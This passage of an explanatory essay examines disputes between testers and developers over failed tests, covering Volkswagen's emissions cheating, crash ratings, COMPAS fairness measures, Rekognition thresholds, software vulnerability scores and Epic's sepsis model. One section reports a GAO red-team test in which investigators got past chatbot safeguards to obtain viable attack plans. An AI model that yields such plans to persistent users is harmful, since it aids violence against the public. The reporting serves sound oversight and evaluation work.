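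After its concealment was exposed, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion in compensation to owners and payments to offset the pollution. A company that expects outsiders to find out has good reason to be honest from the start, but the supervisors who chose concealment in 2014 had already got away with it for years. According to Department of Justice records, the cheating software went into about 585,000 cars in the United States.

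### The four stars that no car could earn

European carmakers had attacked an outside test much more openly in 1997. New cars already had to pass basic crash tests by law, but nobody had published the results, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. On 4 February 1997 Euro NCAP, a new crash-testing programme backed by motoring and consumer organisations and the British and Swedish governments, published ratings for seven small cars, with a maximum of four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars, four others got two, and the Rover 100 got only one, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. Sales of the Rover collapsed and the company withdrew it about six months later, so carmakers had good reason to dislike the ratings.

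Carmakers first said that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass, according to AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since it began, recalls in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* that makers called the tests unfair and four stars impossible. In July 1997, the Volvo S40 became the only one of 13 family cars in its group to earn four stars, according to Euro NCAP's results sheet (1997). The European Commission describes a steady stream of four-star cars from then on.

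Five months is too short to design a new car, so Volvo had presumably designed the S40 before the industry said that such a car could not exist. The objection was therefore probably already false when carmakers made it. Still, these accounts come mostly from Euro NCAP's supporters, who had good reason to remember the industry's rashest claim. The S40 also did not answer the complaint about unfairness. It showed that a car could do well in the test, but accident records are needed to show whether such cars save lives.

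The carmakers erred by making a claim that a single car could disprove. Volkswagen's explanation about driving patterns was safer for the company, because a tester who ruled out one pattern would still have to rule out others.

### The English diesel trial

Diesel cars from many makers emitted more pollution on the road than in the laboratory. ICCT (2015) distinguished Volkswagen's illegal device from the legal use of loopholes, where a maker obeys the letter of a rule but ignores its purpose. In England, around 1.6 million people claimed that other makers had also broken the law. The trial, which opened in October 2025, covered sample cars built between 2012 and 2017 by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan.

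Much of the dispute concerned "thermal windows", software that reduces emissions control outside a certain temperature range. The makers argued that their software complied with the rules and had legitimate engineering purposes. Many diesels feed some exhaust back into the engine to reduce NOx, and in cold conditions this can leave deposits that clog the parts. Auto Express describes thermal windows as a way to protect against this build-up. Unlike a steering-wheel check, a temperature limit can therefore have an honest use, but it can also be a convenient way to pass a test that always takes place in a warm laboratory.

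The High Court gave judgment on 10 July 2026, and the carmakers won on nearly everything. According to the official summary of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the test's emissions limits outside the test. A high reading on the road was therefore not a breach in itself. The judge, Lady Justice Cockerill, held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better when it senses that feature. It was not enough for the claimants to show that the controls worked less well on the road.

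She did rule against a device that changed the engine coolant's target temperature in some Mercedes cars. Mercedes had removed the device in a December 2015 update. She also ruled against a fuel-injection strategy in some older Peugeot and Citroën cars. Three of the 20 sample cars had prohibited devices, according to the claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026).

The makers won mainly because the judge adopted a narrow definition of a defeat device, so the judgment does not show that the rest of the software had good engineering reasons. She added that under a broader definition she would have found more defeat devices, including some in cars from every maker on trial, although most of the allegations would still have failed. If a device did meet the definition, a maker could excuse it as engine protection only if it prevented an immediate risk of damage that made the car dangerous to drive.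 Slow clogging does not seem to qualify. American law is closer to the broader approach, since a feature can count as a defeat device if it weakens emissions controls in normal driving without an adequate justification, whatever its designer intended.

The claimants also had to prove, as outsiders, what software written by the makers did, which is a problem testers complain about. The judge said that analysing the software on paper would usually not prove that it made the emissions controls less effective, and that the claimants would need test data as well. But she found the test data hard to interpret, and no method of isolating the effect of one piece of software satisfied her entirely. A sceptical tester would say that this gives the developer an advantage, while a developer would answer that an accusation on behalf of 1.6 million people should require proof.

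In July, Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals against the findings they had lost, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), and Leigh Day was considering one for the claimants. The court had scheduled a further trial for October 2026 on the consequences of any breaches. Leigh Day says that the ruling puts Britain at odds with much of Europe, so the same software may be lawful on only one side of the Channel.

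### The cases nobody remembers

People remember Volkswagen and the four-star claim because the testers were right. When a developer's innocent explanation holds up, there is usually no scandal and nobody writes about it. The Audi 5000 is an exception, though the broadcast is more famous than the investigation that followed. A forgotten example is the BMW in the West Virginia study. Its reading of ten times the limit on one route would have made an alarming headline, but the car met the limit on the other four routes, and the EPA's notice of September 2015 named only Volkswagen and Audi models.

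The record is also missing the cheats that nobody caught. Volkswagen's device was used for seven model years and was discovered through a small study with a different aim, so some other companies that tried something similar have probably not been caught. Nobody knows which kind of missing case is more common.

The English trial is a somewhat better guide, because the lawyers had to choose the sample cars before they knew how the judge would rule. Three out of 20 is much lower than the Volkswagen case would suggest. But the cars came from a lawsuit rather than a random sample, and the count would have been higher under another definition. A tester can't use it to estimate how likely the next developer's explanation is to be false.

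Even without knowing that, a tester can ask for an explanation that makes a prediction. For example, if hills had caused the Jetta's emissions, the car should have been clean on the fairly flat streets of downtown Los Angeles.

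## The third view: the answer depends on definitions and thresholds

Testing an explanation's predictions can settle a dispute about facts, but a tester and a developer sometimes agree on every number and still disagree about whether the product failed. On the third view, this happens because nobody defined failure before the test. Each side chooses a measure after seeing the results, and the product often does badly on one reasonable measure and well on another.

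The best example is a 2016 dispute over software that American courts used to predict crime, because a researcher later proved that the software could not have satisfied both sides.

### Two measures of the same score

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Officials there mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists searched criminal records for new arrests within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies were more interested in both than in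 low scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those who reoffended, rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those rated higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that higher-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. ProPublica had published both comparisons.

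Each measure also had a precedent. ProPublica followed a 2006 study by a Salvation Army researcher of a different risk score. Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that Northpointe's measure, predictive parity, closely resembles a standard that researchers widely accept for educational and psychological tests. But there was no agreement on which measure applied to COMPAS. One of two researchers who had reviewed 19 such tools in 2013 told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of American studies on whether the scores were racially biased.

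Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in ProPublica's two-year datasets, which kept too many people who reoffended. The mistake makes the shares in the bottom row and the overall reoffending rates too high. Correcting it would not have ended the argument, because it has little effect on the 45% and 23%, which ProPublica calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

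### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that four quantities are tied together for any group of people and any cut-off between "low risk" and "higher risk":

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rated low risk.
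- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score rated higher risk.

The relationship is

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting people. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of them. For every reoffender it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Multiplying these three quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

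Northpointe compared the two groups' positive predictive values (PPV), while ProPublica's headline comparison used false positive rates (FPR). Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the people a score flags go on to reoffend, and the score misses 35% of reoffenders. The groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending, 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 1,200 |
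| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffenders the score flags (65%) | 390 | 312 |
| Everyone the score flags | 650 | 520 |
| Wrongly flagged | 260 | 208 |
| False positive rate | 260 of 600 (43%) | 208 of 720 (29%) |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more of its members. Four in ten flags are wrong in both groups, which means group A gets more false flags. Because group A also has fewer people who don't reoffend, each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged than one in group B.

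In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differ, a score whose flags are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

The proof does not show that the gap had to be that wide. COMPAS also missed 48% of white reoffenders and only 28% of black ones. If it had missed 28% in both groups and its flags had stayed equally reliable, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%, according to the formula. So the difference in base rates accounts for a good part, but not all, of ProPublica's finding.

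A developer could also close the gap by lowering group A's false positive rate to 29%. For its flags to stay 60% reliable, the score would then have to miss 57% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 35% of group B's. That would resolve ProPublica's complaint, but others could object that the score was lenient towards group A.

### What the proof leaves to judgment

Chouldechova's result shows that neither side had to be lying or bad at statistics, and that no amount of extra data from Broward County would have made the two measures agree. But it doesn't settle which measure a court should care about, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

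A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely it is to be right, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway. How much the defendant's risk of a false alarm matters depends on what the court does with the score. If a high score means a longer sentence or higher bail, a false alarm does the defendant serious harm. Officials use some other risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and in those cases a false alarm may benefit the person.

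Choosing the cut-off is also a judgment. Some critics said that ProPublica should have treated only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. That would not have removed the disparity, because ProPublica found that black defendants were then three times as likely as white ones to get a false high-risk rating. Chouldechova adds that such a high cut-off is hard to reconcile with research on how much harm each kind of error does. The estimates she cites make missing a reoffender between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Someone who accepts the upper figure will tolerate many false alarms. However, a missed reoffender harms the public while a false alarm harms the defendant, so any single ratio includes an unstated decision about whose losses count.

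The formula uses whatever base rates it is given, so it can't show whether they are accurate. ProPublica counted people as having reoffended if the police arrested them again. If police are quicker to arrest black people than white people for the same conduct, the measured base rates exaggerate the real difference, and a score can look equally reliable for both groups partly because the arrest records share its bias. A developer who cites the proof as a complete defence is assuming that those records are sound.

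### Rekognition's default setting

The COMPAS dispute was about which error to count, while the Rekognition dispute was about a threshold that customers could change. Rekognition is a face-recognition service that Amazon sold to police, among other customers. It compares two faces, produces a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is above the threshold, which was 80% by default.

In July 2018, Jacob Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, published *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU had used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default threshold, to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with other people. Nearly 40% of those 28 were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

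Amazon did not deny that this could happen, but said that 80% was fine for everyday uses such as recognising objects and that police should set the threshold higher. A spokesperson told reporters that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, later wrote that the recommendation was 99%. He reported that Amazon had used that setting to search for members of Congress in a collection of more than 850,000 faces and had found no false matches. He also complained that the ACLU had not published its data and methods in detail.

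The ACLU's result can look alarming or trivial depending on whether one counts errors per person searched or per comparison. Rekognition produced false matches for 28 of the 535 people searched, or about 5%. But comparing 535 faces with 25,000 others takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so if each of the 28 had one false match, the software was wrong about once in 480,000 comparisons. The 5% figure is more useful for police work, because an officer searches for a person and sees whatever matches the software returns.

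Amazon's finding of zero false matches is also not enough to judge whether 99% is a workable threshold. That requires the rate of missed matches too, because raising the threshold cuts false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. A police force that misses too many suspects will be tempted to lower the threshold again.

Amazon had a reasonable point that a general-purpose service has no single correct threshold. A business that tags celebrity photographs can tolerate errors that a detective can't. The ACLU's test therefore does not show that Rekognition was incapable of accurate matching. But the ACLU was worried about police who used the product as Amazon supplied it, and Amazon's reply answers that worry only if police changed the default threshold. In January 2019 a spokesman for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a well-known Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo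 that the office did not use a confidence threshold at all. Investigators received the five closest faces and judged for themselves whether any matched.

One sheriff's office doesn't show how police in general behave, and a list that a detective reviews is less dangerous than an automatic arrest. But developers know that many customers never change default settings, and Amazon chose this default. It could have set the default for police accounts to 99%. Instead it left the matter to its documentation, so it bears some of the responsibility for what happened when police ignored the advice.

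A second dispute followed the same month, when Raji and Buolamwini (2019) published *Actionable Auditing*. They tested how well five companies' software told men's faces from women's, using photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Amazon's software was wrong about 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

Amazon objected that guessing a person's gender is a separate function from matching faces, that the researchers had tested an old version, and that they had not used the recommended 99% threshold. The first objection is correct, and it matters to anyone who cites the audit as proof that police will identify the wrong person. But it does not rebut the audit's finding, which was about gender. Amazon also blurred its own distinction by replying with a face-matching result of no false matches among a million faces.

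The complaint that testers used an old version applies to almost any audit, since developers update their software while testers are still writing up, and it is a reason to test again. Amazon also reported a newer internal test of more than 12,000 images, in which it found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how well the software classified gender. That was the most relevant part of its reply, but Amazon ran the test itself.

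### Did the chatbots' safeguards fail?

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. It made the results public on 18 November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all four produced information that investigators judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The safeguards triggered in every test, meaning the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got past them each time.

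A separate dispute then arose over whether the safeguards had "failed." *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of 11 outlets' coverage, contrasts two accounts. GAO wrote that the safeguards triggered and investigators circumvented them, while an investigator said that they failed. The summary of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) also uses "failed."

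OpenAI also used a different count. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, which means 99% complied. GAO counted whole attempts rather than individual responses, and found that the platforms failed in all four.

GAO's unit is better for judging the danger, because an attacker needs only one usable plan, however many refusals come before it. Several answers that each comply with a policy may also add up to something its writers would never have approved. OpenAI's figure is still useful to an engineer looking for the replies that went wrong, but it is less reassuring than it looks. If lapses came at random at that rate, a user would have an even chance of getting at least one within about 75 replies.

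"Viable" needed a definition too. According to Brinsa, GAO called information viable if someone who planned an attack with it could probably carry out the plan. It consulted experts and checked parts of the plans in person. A tester with a stricter definition might have asked whether the chatbots supplied anything an attacker could not find elsewhere. The chatbots might have passed that test, because GAO acknowledges on the summary page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information was not new. GAO was concerned that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

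The companies' other objections were about evidence. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content, but it could not verify GAO's results, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO had withheld details to prevent misuse, though *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it shared its findings with companies that asked. ABC News also reports that investigators tested each platform only once, so the results show that someone could get past the safeguards but not how often an attempt would succeed.

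"Failed" is a fair word if the purpose of a safeguard is to keep dangerous information from a persistent user, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the safeguards did nothing. Refusals may deter less determined people, and a suspension may alert the company. GAO's table avoids the problem by listing separately, for each platform, whether it refused, removed information or suspended the account, and whether the user got past its guardrails.

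### Fixing the definition before the test

A sceptical tester will object that "it depends on definitions" is what a company with a bad result would like everyone to believe. A developer with plenty of data can usually find some measure on which its product passes. Amazon raised the threshold it recommended to police from "at least 95%" to 99% within days of the ACLU's test, and a reader might wonder whether it would have gone higher if 99% had produced false matches too. Testers can also be selective, by picking the most alarming percentage from their results.

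The remedy is to set the definition before anyone sees the results. GAO partly did this. Brinsa writes that the agency had decided to test each platform for at most 24 working hours, and to stop sooner if the answers began to look usable for an attack. A chatbot that gave no such answers in that time would have passed, so the result could have favoured the companies. But the companies had not agreed to that rule, so OpenAI could count responses instead.

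A common measure of a risk score is how often it ranks the riskier of two people higher, with 50% being no better than chance. In its own study of COMPAS, Northpointe cited a rule of thumb that 70% or more is satisfactory and 60% to 70% is low to moderate. The company's result was 68%. ProPublica got 63.6% using the low, medium and high labels and 66.4% using the full scale. Citing the rule didn't commit Northpointe to meeting it, but COMPAS fell short of the satisfactory level in both sides' tests.

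A definition fixed early can still be a bad one. A developer that writes its own threshold can set it where the product is sure to pass, and engineers who know a test in advance can design the product to cheat it, as Volkswagen's did. People can also argue over an existing threshold, as METR and Anthropic did over an early-warning threshold. But settling the definition later is usually worse. In the English diesel trial, the judge settled what "defeat device" meant years after the makers had sold the cars, and her choice decided much of the case.

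Broward County could have had the argument over COMPAS before it scored anyone. As the buyer, it could have asked for flags that were equally reliable for both groups, equal false positive rates, and equal false negative rates. Northpointe would have had to reply that no score that makes mistakes can meet all three requirements when the groups' base rates differ. The county would then have had to choose publicly which requirement to give up.

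## Do test results predict harm in ordinary use?

Even when both sides agree in advance on what counts as a failure, a test is only useful if products that fail it go on to hurt more people than products that pass. The three views first disagree about whether this happens. Many testers assume it does unless someone shows otherwise, while developers tend to doubt it until it has been shown. The third view is that the answer depends on which harm is counted.

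Checking how well a test predicts harm requires both the test results and records of what later happened to people who used the products. Cars have the best records, because governments count road deaths and police write reports on crashes.

### Crash ratings and driver deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American tester, rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In the side-impact test it introduced in 2003, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared the ratings with the outcomes of American crashes from 2000 to 2009. They counted deaths using a federal census of fatal crashes and estimated the number of drivers in left-side crashes from a national sample of police reports. They studied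 only cars with standard side airbags, so differences in death risk between ratings could not simply reflect whether cars had those airbags.

| Rating for driver protection | Drivers killed | Drivers in left-side crashes (estimate) | Deaths per 100,000 drivers | Adjusted risk compared with "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 163,657 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 32,390 | 136 | 64% lower |
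| Marginal | 99 | 52,072 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 18,433 | 347 | – |

The adjustment addresses General Motors' objection about its pickups, that different vehicles attract different drivers. Dividing deaths by crashes instead of by registered cars already removes much of the effect of reckless drivers, who crash more often. But age and vehicle weight also affect a driver's chance of surviving a crash. Drivers aged 65 and over were about twice as likely to die as those aged 30 to 64, and an extra 227 kg of vehicle weight cut the odds of death by about 18%. Teoh and Lund therefore used logistic regression, a statistical method that in effect compares drivers of similar age and the same sex in vehicles of similar type and weight. The odds of death were 76% lower in good cars than in poor ones before these adjustments and 70% lower after them, so driver and weight differences explained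 little of the gap.

Per registered car, cars rated good had 68% fewer deaths than those rated poor among people sitting on the side that was hit. They also had 65% fewer deaths in rear crashes, which is a little suspicious because the test does not imitate rear crashes. Teoh and Lund suggest that a stronger passenger compartment helps in any crash, and the compartment's strength was the part of the rating most closely related to survival. It may also be that more careful people bought the better cars. Age and sex are crude measures of caution, so the 70% estimate may be too high, though the benefit is very probably real.

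IIHS's frontal tests have predicted driver deaths less consistently. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) found that in head-on crashes between rated vehicles, a driver's odds of death were about 74% lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor, with a confidence interval from 28% to 91%. Across all two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, the difference was 34% and not statistically significant.

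In 2012 IIHS added a small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h. This imitates clipping a tree or the corner of another car, and much of the force misses the structures that normally absorb a frontal crash. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found, after similar adjustments, that drivers of good-rated cars were only 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones.

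That figure probably understates how much a good rating helps in the crashes that the test imitates. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that federal records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash. When the test began, small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in the older frontal test. If a good rating helped only in that quarter, a 12% reduction overall would mean a reduction of nearly half in small-overlap crashes. That estimate depends on the assumption, and nobody has measured the actual reduction.

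### How Swedish researchers correct for weight

IIHS employees wrote all of these American studies, so it helps that Swedish researchers have checked a different programme with a different method. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared the two drivers in the same collision. The relative risk in the rated car is

R = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) / (*x*₁ + *x*₃)

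where *x*₁ is the number of crashes that injured both drivers, *x*₂ the number that injured only the driver of the rated car, and *x*₃ the number that injured only the other driver. Because both cars were in the same crash, a violent collision counts equally against both.

For three-star cars, 68 crashes severely injured or killed both drivers, 59 only the driver of the three-star car and 140 only the other driver. Drivers of three-star cars were therefore severely injured or killed 0.61 times as often as the drivers they collided with (127/208). The ratio for two-star cars was 0.92. In a collision the heavier car changes speed less, and the three-star cars weighed 1,450 kg on average, while the cars they hit weighed 1,297 kg. Lie and Tingvall estimated from the crash records that each 100 kg changed the risk by 7%, and used this to adjust the ratios to cars of equal weight. The adjusted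 ratios were 0.75 for three stars and 0.89 for two, so weight accounted for more than half of the original gap.

In one study, the risk of severe or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in two-star or unrated cars, but the risk of minor injury was no lower. The data were thin, with only 59 severe crashes involving four-star cars, and the method did not adjust for the drivers' ages.

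Later Swedish data are much better. In *Developments in car crash safety*, presented in 2019, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed 202,360 two-car crashes. Five-star cars had a 40% lower risk of fatal injury than two-star cars (±16 percentage points) and a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury (±4 points).

By contrast, a British study of 1,259 people in crashes that resembled the Euro NCAP tests found no significant relationship between the test scores and death or severe injury (Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010, *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test*). But its estimates were very imprecise. In one comparison, the odds of severe head injury in lower-rated cars could have been anything from 0.2 to 1.7 times the odds in the safest group. That range includes a large benefit from good ratings, so the study is weak evidence that ratings don't matter.

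Crash ratings generally predict deaths and serious injuries, which supports the testers. But the evidence concerns groups of cars, and Lie and Tingvall warn that Euro NCAP cannot predict outcomes car by car. These studies therefore don't rule out a maker's claim that its own low-rated model is an exception.

### Strengthening only the side that gets tested

A test can predict harm well until manufacturers start designing products to score well on it. IIHS ran the small-overlap test on the driver's side only, because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

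IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports small overlap crash tests on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all rated good for the driver. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for the passenger. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor, because the passenger side caved in 13 inches (33 cm) further than the driver's side and the door came open. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the front door tore off.

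When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and Rogue had different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also caved in considerably more on the passenger side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side alone, a difference nobody could see. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, the research paper behind the announcement, Mueller and Nolan (2016) concluded that makers needed to consider both sides.

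Reinforcing only the driver's side did protect drivers better and, unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, deceived nobody about how the car performed in the test. IIHS also bears some responsibility, because it had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and expected them to fix the passenger's side later. It began rating passenger protection in 2017, but some makers were slow to improve it. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that Ford had reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year.

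The RAV4 and the Honda CR-V did well on both sides in the older moderate-overlap test. IIHS attributed this to makers selling the same models in countries that drive on the left, where other organisations run that test on the right-hand side of the car. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so makers had no such reason to strengthen both sides. Makers gain less from gaming a test by strengthening only the side it hits when a second tester chooses different conditions.

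Teoh and Monfort's validation study counted only drivers, so a car that protected the driver well but the passenger poorly would have appeared in their data as a success. It is still unclear how many passengers died because their side was weaker. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) credit IIHS's tests with saving 48,352 lives, but they found only 3% fewer deaths among belted people in the front seats of cars with a good passenger-side rating than in cars with lower ones. That comparison includes drivers, whom the passenger-side test was not meant to help, and does not adjust for age or vehicle weight.

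### Most "critical" software flaws are never used

In software, a bad rating is a much weaker predictor of actual harm. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* explains that the usual severity score, CVSS, takes account of how complicated an attack would be and what access the attacker would need. The score also covers how much damage a successful attack could do, but it does not estimate whether anyone will try one. The security training organisation SANS points out that a flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than one scored 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

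Heaton (2026), a consultant, counted 54,012 flaws with severity scores of 9.0 or higher and found evidence of real attacks on 626 of them, or 1.2%. He published the analysis as *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* and corrected it in October. He also found that 188 of 1,733 exploited flaws scored below 7, so a company that fixed only flaws scored 7 or more would have left those open. More of the exploited flaws may have scored below 7 at first, because he used current scores, which tend to rise over time.

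The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers have exploited about 1.4% of all flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this share held steady in November, even though VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026, roughly twice the total for 2025.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in a period by the number of all flaws published in that period. The result fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, when VulnCheck newly listed 495 flaws. Some of the 495 were older flaws, so the 1.4% is not the share of that period's published flaws that were exploited. Half of the 495 took more than 80 days from publication to reach VulnCheck's list, so a sudden rise in published flaws lowers the percentage before attackers have had time to use the new ones. The tracking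 site Zero Day Clock refuses to divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws without any change in attacks.

The count of exploited flaws also depends on who is counting. Google found 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig 2026, *Google*). Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists, had 674 over eight months. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* cites evidence that about 12,000 flaws are exploited every month, most of which must be old. A developer and a tester could each honestly cite a different one of these counts and reach opposite conclusions.

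Prediction scores are meant to supply the probability that CVSS leaves out. The best known is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Empirical Security, whose staff helped create EPSS, judges such scores by two measures. Efficiency is the share of flaws selected for repair that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that are selected. In Heaton's data, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 or higher has an efficiency of 1.2% and a coverage of 36%. Lowering the cut-off to 7 raises coverage to 89% but requires many more repairs. A good prediction score should catch as many exploited flaws with fewer repairs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement over the previous version, though this figure comes from the score's own makers. All such scores are limited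 to data on attacks that someone noticed.

### Why a low share does not make one flaw harmless

These figures support Stenberg's complaint that a frightening score often means little. But the fact that attackers use only 1.4% of flaws does not justify a developer in dismissing a particular one, because that figure is an average over everything from hobby projects to hospital systems, and attackers do not choose at random.

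In November 2026 researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free medical records software that an estimated 100,000 providers use. VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) reports that five of the flaws were being exploited within 24 hours of receiving CVE numbers. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, and in some of them intruders stole database passwords and installed a hidden way back in. The US government's list of exploited flaws still included none of these flaws. Attacks on decoys do not show that any clinic lost records, but a clinic that relied on the average would have made a serious mistake.

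If each of 50 independent flaws has a 1.4% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is also about 51%. The share of flaws that attackers exploit may be low partly because of the warnings, since attackers have little use for a flaw that everyone has fixed. A developer who cites the low share as proof that the warnings were unnecessary has to rule out this explanation.

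### Epic's sepsis alarm

Hospitals can check a prediction against what happened to each patient. Epic, a medical records software company, sold American hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83). Northpointe used the same measure for COMPAS.

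In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and got an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they chose, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis, compared with about 7% of all stays, so an alarm was fairly weak evidence of sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

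Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers should before using it, and had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases than the 67% already missed, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is better, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the original model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

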